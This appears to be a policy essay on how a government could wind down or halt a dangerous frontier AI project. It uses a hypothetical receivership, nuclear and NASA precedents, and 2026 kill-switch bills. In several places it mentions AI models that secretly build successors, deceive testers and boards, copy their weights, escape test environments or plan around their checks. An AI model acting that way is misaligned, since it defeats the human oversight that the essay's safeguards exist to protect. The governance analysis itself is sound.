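Ordinary bankruptcy would not fill the gap. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) point out that Congress did not anticipate assets such as adjusted model parameters when it wrote the US Bankruptcy Code. In *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, the law firm Baker Donelson calls the overlap between AI and bankruptcy "largely uncharted." A bankruptcy court also normally tries to get creditors as much money as possible, and selling the weights might be the easiest way to do that.

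### The first day

In a hypothetical case, Congress has passed a receivership law for dangerous AI projects. A company called Northgate finds that its newest model has been secretly working on its own successor. Northgate is profitable and wants to continue, but the government appoints a receiver.

The receiver's staff would need to arrive at Northgate's offices and data centres at the same time, and send orders to any cloud companies that rented it chips. They would first block large transfers of data out of the company and cancel employees' and AI agents' access to the weights. Then they would stop the training runs, which they could do within minutes. Each run would have left saved copies from which someone could restart it, so the staff would have to secure those too.

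The US government has already made an AI company act this quickly. In June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). But Anthropic's own engineers switched off the models and kept custody of them. A receiver would take control of systems it had never run, perhaps from people who thought the order was wrong.

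Northgate's closure plan would therefore need to name the engineers who could help and list where all the weights are stored. Officials should keep the plan away from the company's models, and a receiver would take a foolish risk by asking the best of them to organise the closure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, warns that a model may read the checks on it and plan around them, or act faster than a person can respond.

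### The first month

During the first week, the receiver would compare the closure plan with what its staff found. Copies of the weights might be on backup drives, at cloud companies or on government systems. The receiver would move the copies it needed into secure storage that no single official could open, and list any that were missing.

The receiver would also have to decide which services were safe to continue. Suppose Northgate's older models had run for a year without serious trouble, and hospitals used them to summarise patient records. The receiver could keep those models running unchanged on a fixed number of chips and forbid their use in AI research. It would keep the dangerous model switched off, even if customers had paid for it.

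Customers would need a firm date for the end of the service, perhaps 90 days away, and some might struggle to meet it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a manual backup is worthless unless an organisation has staff who can still do the work and practise doing it. A hospital that had dismissed its record clerks might need more time or have to switch to another company's model. The receiver could grant such a customer an extension without letting research resume.

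The receiver would promise the staff six months' pay, with bonuses for those who helped close the project safely. It should not tie any bonus to a sale or a restart. It could pay researchers not to work for competitors during those six months. This would slow the spread of Northgate's methods, although the researchers would still know them afterwards.

Meanwhile the receiver would cancel orders for new chips, leases on unfinished data centres and contracts to develop models for the armed forces. Suppliers could claim their direct losses but not the profits they had hoped to make.

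### Paying the creditors

In the second and third months, the receiver would collect claims and work out what it could pay. The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars. It assumes Northgate has $20 billion in cash, $25 billion from selling equipment and $5 billion left over from six months of safe services. The last column shows what would happen if the receiver also sold the weights for $100 billion.

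| Claim, in order of payment | Amount owed | Paid without selling the weights | Paid if it sells the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, security and other closing costs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Secured lenders | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Customers and injured people | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suppliers and other creditors | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Shareholders | Whatever is left | 0 | 85 |

If the receiver kept the weights off the market, suppliers would get 62.5 cents for each dollar Northgate owed them and shareholders would get nothing. If it sold the weights, every creditor would get their money back and shareholders would share $85 billion. The FDIC has a legal duty to get as much as it can for a failed bank's assets, and a receiver with the same duty would have to sell the dangerous model.

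Even selling the equipment would be a problem, because the highest bidders for Northgate's chips would probably be other frontier projects, which could use them to train larger models. The receiver might have to accept a lower price from a buyer who agreed not to use them that way.

Injured people should be paid before suppliers, because a halt would destroy most of the value that a court could use to compensate them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warned that a sudden liability of about $20 billion could bankrupt several AI start-ups and leave victims with only part of what they were owed. Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion then and is worth many times more now, but that value depends on future models, which a halted company would not be making.

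### Deciding what to destroy

By the fourth month, the receiver would have to decide what to do with the weights. It should keep records of accidents, test results and any evidence investigators needed. It should normally destroy the dangerous model and the saved copies from its training. Older models that had proved safe could go to a company that agreed to do no more than keep them running.

There is some precedent for destroying AI models, as New Consensus notes, because the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has made companies delete them as a penalty for privacy violations. The Constitution's protection of free speech is probably not a serious obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it likely protects model algorithms but not weights. A receiver could therefore destroy Northgate's weights more easily than it could stop Northgate's researchers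 from publishing their methods.

Safety researchers might ask to keep one copy. They would have a good case if the model showed a kind of deception they could not reproduce in a weaker model. But while the copy existed, a spy might steal it or an agency might find a use for it. The researchers should have to specify the experiment, explain why records of the model's behaviour would not be enough, and carry it out by a set date.

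In the sixth month, the receiver would end the last services, make its final payments and destroy the remaining copies in front of independent witnesses. The witnesses could not, however, rule out a hidden copy.

### Where the comparison fails

The FDIC has little reason to keep running a failed bank. It does not need more mortgages or cash machines, and its insurance fund may lose more money the longer it runs the bank. A government that seized an AI model, by contrast, might want to keep using it and train a better one.

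The reason for closing an AI company would also be harder to measure. Accountants can disagree about the value of a loan, but the 2% limit is at least a numerical standard. No comparable number shows that an AI project has gone out of control. Congress could specify warning signs, such as a model copying its own weights or secretly changing its training, but a company might then learn to avoid those signs without making its models safer.

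Northgate's shareholders would have much more to lose than a failed bank's. If the company were worth as much as Anthropic, a halt might cost them most of $965 billion. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Officials could argue that they were stopping a danger, not taking property, but they might lose in court. If the government then had to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, officials would be tempted to restart the company to earn the money back.

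A receiver would also have trouble with foreign offices and copied weights. *Who Can Say No?* points out that bank supervision works less well across borders, and that nobody can recall model weights like a faulty product. An American receiver could close Northgate's foreign offices only with help from other governments. If someone abroad already had the weights, the receiver could shut down the company without stopping use of the model.

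### What the law would need to say

The law would need to replace the rules that make a bank's receiver seek the highest price, or let a conservator continue indefinitely.

| Issue | Rule for banks or Fannie Mae | Rule for a dangerous AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover money, or preserve the company | Wind the project down, even if creditors lose money |
| Development | A conservator can continue the business | No further training, and no use of models for AI research |
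| Government use | No specific ban | No agency may use the dangerous model or receive a copy |
| Deadline | Up to five years for a bridge bank, none for Fannie Mae | Six months, with one possible extension of three months |
| Courts | They cannot order the receiver or conservator to stop its work | They can enforce the winding-down and review the reasons for it |

The ban on training would have to cover small adjustments to existing models as well as new training runs. Otherwise, the receiver could keep improving Northgate's models and describe the work as maintenance. The only exception should be changes needed to shut a system down safely, which the receiver should explain to the court in writing.

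The ban on government use would have to cover copies that agencies already held. If the Pentagon had been running the dangerous model on its own systems, it would have to switch off that copy too. Officials would be reluctant to accept this during a war, but without this rule they could close the company and keep the model for themselves.

A deadline is useful only if the law specifies what happens when it passes. If the receiver needed permission to destroy the weights, any delay would leave the government holding them. The law should require destruction on the final day unless a court has approved a specific reason to wait. The receiver's funding should run out soon afterwards, apart from money to guard evidence and pay late claims.

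Courts would need different powers at different stages. Northgate should be able to challenge the seizure within days, but training should stay stopped while the judge considers the evidence. If the judge found that the government had invented or badly exaggerated the danger, Northgate's owners would get the company back. The receiver should not destroy any model until this first review is over, so that the company could resume its work after a mistaken pause, though the pause would still be expensive.

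After that, the court's main task would be to ensure that the receiver finished. It could not rely on shareholders to help, since many would prefer a restart. The law should also let someone with no financial interest, such as a state attorney general, sue if the receiver resumed training or gave a copy to an agency. The law would have to omit both clauses that protected FHFA. A judge could then order the receiver to stop, and the receiver could not defend its decision by saying that it served the government's interests.

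## Can the power to halt be kept separate from the power to operate?

A government that took over an AI project could let one body run it and give another the power to halt it. Officials who wanted to train the next model would then need the consent of people who gained nothing from it. The United States has tried similar arrangements with nuclear reactors and the space shuttle, and they worked best where the second body could legally forbid something. But a president can now dismiss the members of such a body much more easily, because the Supreme Court struck down a common form of job protection in June 2026.

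### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the new industry and to decide which reactors were safe.

These jobs soon conflicted. A group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers wrote that they lacked enough information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission kept their letter confidential and approved construction two months later. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though hardly any radiation escaped.

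The commission could be strict too. In 1964 its staff objected to a reactor planned near the San Andreas Fault in California, and the power company gave up the site within days. But by the early 1970s some of the commission's own specialists publicly doubted the emergency systems for cooling a damaged reactor, and critics in Congress no longer trusted the commission to judge those systems fairly.

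Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, moving its licensing and inspection staff to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its reactor research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a working reactor, and sometimes did. In March 1979 it shut five because engineers had miscalculated how well the reactors' pipes would withstand an earthquake. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and kept it shut for about two years.

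Companies could still talk the regulators out of a shutdown. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an urgent inspection, but let it run six weeks past their deadline. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid and left only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

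The 1974 law also left out the nuclear weapons factories. The agency that ran them continued to judge their safety. A seized AI project would resemble a secret weapons factory more than a commercial power station.

### The Safety Board can only recommend

Congress partly filled that gap in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the Department of Energy must let the board into its nuclear sites and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. If the board finds an imminent or severe danger, it can take its recommendation to the president, who decides what to do.

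The board cannot halt work itself, but its warnings have helped persuade others to do so. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused work in the plutonium building after the board and other specialists criticised the precautions there against an accidental chain reaction. The laboratory took more than three years to resume all the work.

The board depends on access to the sites it inspects. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting what its staff and contractors could share with the board. The board objected, and Congress strengthened the board's right to information the next year.

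A board with these powers could warn that a seized project's model was deceiving its testers. If the managers disagreed, they could still train the next model, much as Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against his scientific advisers' recommendation.

### NASA after *Columbia*

In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from orbit, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

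The accident's investigators found that the managers responsible for the schedule and budget also had too much control over safety decisions. They recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the engineering requirements and rule on any request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so that a shuttle manager could not cut its budget.

NASA set up such an authority and revised it in early 2006. That June, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety declared the shuttle *Discovery* "no-go" because more foam might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely.

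The new system made the dissent visible, and Griffin had to take responsibility for overruling it. But it did not stop the launch, because the same person was in charge of both the shuttle programme and its critics.

### A design for a state AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger checks for a government AGI project. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme danger could stop a training run immediately by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order. This colleague would avoid all contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

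Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, they would take it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

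The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. For security, the data centres would have no outside network connection, so the president could not shut them down remotely and would have to go through the same designated colleague.

The board would be led by civilians and made up of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress. It would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority:

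- before the main training run starts
- after that run, before further training adjusts the model
- before the project uses the model internally
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computers

At each stage, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptably low. The board could forbid a step as unsafe, but it would not negotiate with other countries or decide how to use AI strategically.

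Letting so many people stop a run would waste little computing time if each pause were short. Suppose 200 people can each stop a run for an hour, and each does so mistakenly on one day in 1,000. The project would lose an average of 12 minutes a day, less than 1% of its computing time, plus whatever time it needed to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might use the power for sabotage, and suggests that requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

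Requiring a supermajority makes it harder to approve a dangerous step. In the next table, each of five board members has a 90% chance of approving a safe step and a 40% chance of approving a dangerous one. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the members' judgements as independent.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe step | Chance of approving a dangerous step |
|---|---|---|
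| Three of five | 99% | 32% |
| Four of five | 92% | 9% |
| All five | 59% | 1% |

All five board members would read the same safety case, so a model that deceived the testers might deceive the whole board. Requiring four votes may therefore be a worse compromise than it looks.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before developers could train the model, so she thinks pauses would probably be necessary. If the board applied her standard strictly, it might have to stop the project for years. Its members would then face strong pressure to accept a weaker case, especially if China seemed to be catching up.

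### Who could stop a model under the 2026 proposals?

Several proposals before Congress would let officials stop a dangerous model. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

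| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence director | Any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The release of a dangerous model, or the model itself in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a new Commerce Department regulator | The release of any advanced model without approval |
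| FRONTIER Act | The government, through a new Commerce Department regulator | Dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | The release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in controlling development. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use this to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would be available almost at once. One of the bill's sponsors says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

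Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make a halt much harder. To block a model, the government would have to foresee more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would decide whether to stop the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

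All five proposals would leave a company operating the model, so they would separate the power to halt from the power to operate. A takeover would remove that separation. The Commerce Secretary might then have to stop a project run by the Defence Secretary, and both secretaries report to the same president. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business, so it might have some of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest even before a takeover.

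### Easy to stop, hard to restart

In a seized project, the director, the president and the halt board should each be able to order a stop alone, but restarting the work should need several people's approval. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* points out that Anthropic's draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. If the department hesitated, nobody else could order the stop.

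Permission to train should also expire. If the board approved a run for 30 days and then failed to agree on an extension, the run would end. Managers would gain nothing by delaying a vote or withholding a report. If Congress had already required the project to wind down, the board would only have to rule on exceptions, such as a small experiment that safety researchers thought essential.

The board would need its own information, so its inspectors should work inside the project, run their own tests and read the training records without needing the managers' permission. In early December 2026 the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Outsiders could notice problems that staff miss, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness because it would let companies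 pay their own evaluators, though the payment could not depend on the result.

A right to inspect is of little use without enough inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for government approval is only as strong as the regulator's staff and tools. It adds that with only about five frontier companies to check, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Inspection of a single seized project would be even easier to staff, provided the board could match the project's salaries.

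The board would also need some physical control. It could hold part of the encryption key needed to load the model weights, so the operator could not start a run without the board's part. It could also control a switch that cuts power to the training chips. But it should not hold the whole key or have a large computing centre of its own, because then it could run the model itself.

The two bodies would have to rehearse a halt before they needed one. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence even if nobody knows what evidence should trigger it or whether the procedure works. A rehearsal at a seized project might reveal that a run automatically restarted from a saved copy after someone cut the power.

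The board's money should come from a source the operator does not control, as the *Columbia* investigators recommended for NASA. Congress could fund the board permanently while making the operator request new money every year. The board would then keep its funding even if the lawmakers writing the budget disliked its caution, and the project would stop if Congress failed to agree on a budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can fund an agency, in that case the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, without voting on its money each year.

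### Could a president dismiss the board?

The main objection to dividing the powers is that one president would command both bodies. A president who wanted development to continue could dismiss anyone who refused to approve the next model.

President Trump did something close to this at the NRC. In May 2025 he ordered the agency to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, with four years left in Hanson's term. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been given no such reason. His dismissal showed the remaining commissioners that the legal protection might not save their jobs.

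A year later the U.S. Supreme Court largely settled the matter in the president's favour. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because they did not fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies.

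The ruling directly concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but officials at dozens of other agencies have similar protections from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes these as on "precarious legal footing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some former officials feared the ruling would politicise the regulation of nuclear energy, among other things. A board that could order a state AI project to stop would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so its members would probably have no protection from dismissal.

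The majority's reasoning has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not an independent expert, and the justices argued that the public should know whom to blame. If a board mistakenly halted an AI project that the country needed in a war, many people would want an elected leader to be able to overrule it. But the same rule would let a president who mistakenly thought a model was safe overrule a board that was right to halt the project.

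The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case decided the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, when the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove one of the central bank's governors while her lawsuit continued. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the justices relied on the history of the country's first national banks, which also operated independently of the president. An AI board could argue that it needed the same freedom from political pressure, but it could not cite a similar precedent from the 1790s.

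Creating a new department would not solve the problem either. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The department's head would sit in the cabinet, and presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries.

### What dismissal would not achieve

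A president can dismiss a board member but does not gain that member's vote by doing so. Suppose the law forbids a training run unless four of five board members approve it. If the president dismisses three, the remaining two cannot approve a run, and the project has to wait for replacements. The Senate would have to confirm them, and the law that lets presidents appoint temporary officials does not cover members of most boards like this.

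The rule would turn a dismissal into a public delay of weeks or months. That could matter a great deal if the president was acting in haste. It would matter less if the president's party controlled the Senate and could quickly confirm loyal replacements, or if the threat of dismissal persuaded the existing members to approve the run.

The president might also order the project to ignore the board, arguing that Congress could not restrict the commander-in-chief during an emergency. The board's best protection would then be its part of the encryption key, provided its staff refused to hand that part over and the operator had not secretly copied the weights. A determined president could still continue, but more people would have to break the law.

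Separation would help most against pressures inside the project. A manager who feared missing a deadline, or an agency that wanted a better cyber weapon, could not keep the project running just by overruling a colleague. The president would have to take responsibility for continuing, as Griffin did at NASA.

### Could judges hold the power?

Federal judges have the protection the board would lack, since they normally serve for life and a president cannot dismiss them. Under Anthropic's draft, though, the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a model, so the work would continue until a judge agreed. If the government itself ran the project, it might never ask. A better rule would make the project's managers ask a judge for permission before each large training run.

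A court that heard only from the project's managers would probably approve most training runs. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret government requests to spy on people inside the United States, usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 requests. The judges were less compliant than that figure suggests, because they often made officials change a request before approving it. In 2013 the court's presiding judge estimated that this had happened to about a quarter of requests over three months.

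Judges would need independent experts to explain the risks, and someone with security clearance to argue against each run. They might defer to the president, as the appeals court in Washington did in Anthropic's case in April. Some would doubt that approving a training run is a judge's job, since the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding legal disputes.

Congress might avoid that last problem by creating a specialised court like the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. The Supreme Court has explicitly left open whether Congress can protect such judges from dismissal. This looks like one of the more promising ways to keep the power to halt away from the president, but the court would need a precise legal standard, since "Is this model safe enough?" would be too vague.

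### Could Congress or another country?

Congress cannot simply keep the power to halt the project for itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not overturn an official's decision on its own. Both houses have to pass a law, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each house must vote to override. A training run might finish before Congress could pass a law to stop it.

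Congress has more power if it acts in advance. It could pass a law under which the project's authority and funding expired every six months, so that continuing would need the agreement of both houses, as it did with the supersonic airliner. The risk is that renewal becomes routine, particularly if the only members who know what the project is doing are enthusiasts, as happened on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

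No single president could dismiss an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model, but its inspectors can only report what they find and cannot close a nuclear plant. A government can also expel them, as North Korea did in 2002 before announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Sharing the key with an ally would be a stronger safeguard. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer turned separate keys. The two countries trusted each other, but neither could fire the missiles alone. An ally could similarly keep part of the key to a seized AI model outside the United States. To resume training, the president would need the ally's consent or another copy of the weights.

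American officials would strongly resist giving an ally part of the key. They would worry about spies, and about the ally's government falling or changing its mind during a war. China might also doubt that a close American ally would ever refuse Washington. Giving Beijing part of the key would be more convincing to China, but few American presidents would agree to it unless China gave Washington similar power over its own leading projects.

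Any such agreement would need reliable ways to check what both countries were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national laboratory should start developing them with a team outside the AI project. The team would not handle the models, so its members would need less strict security clearances, which would let them work with foreign scientists. They could also continue their work if the AI project closed.
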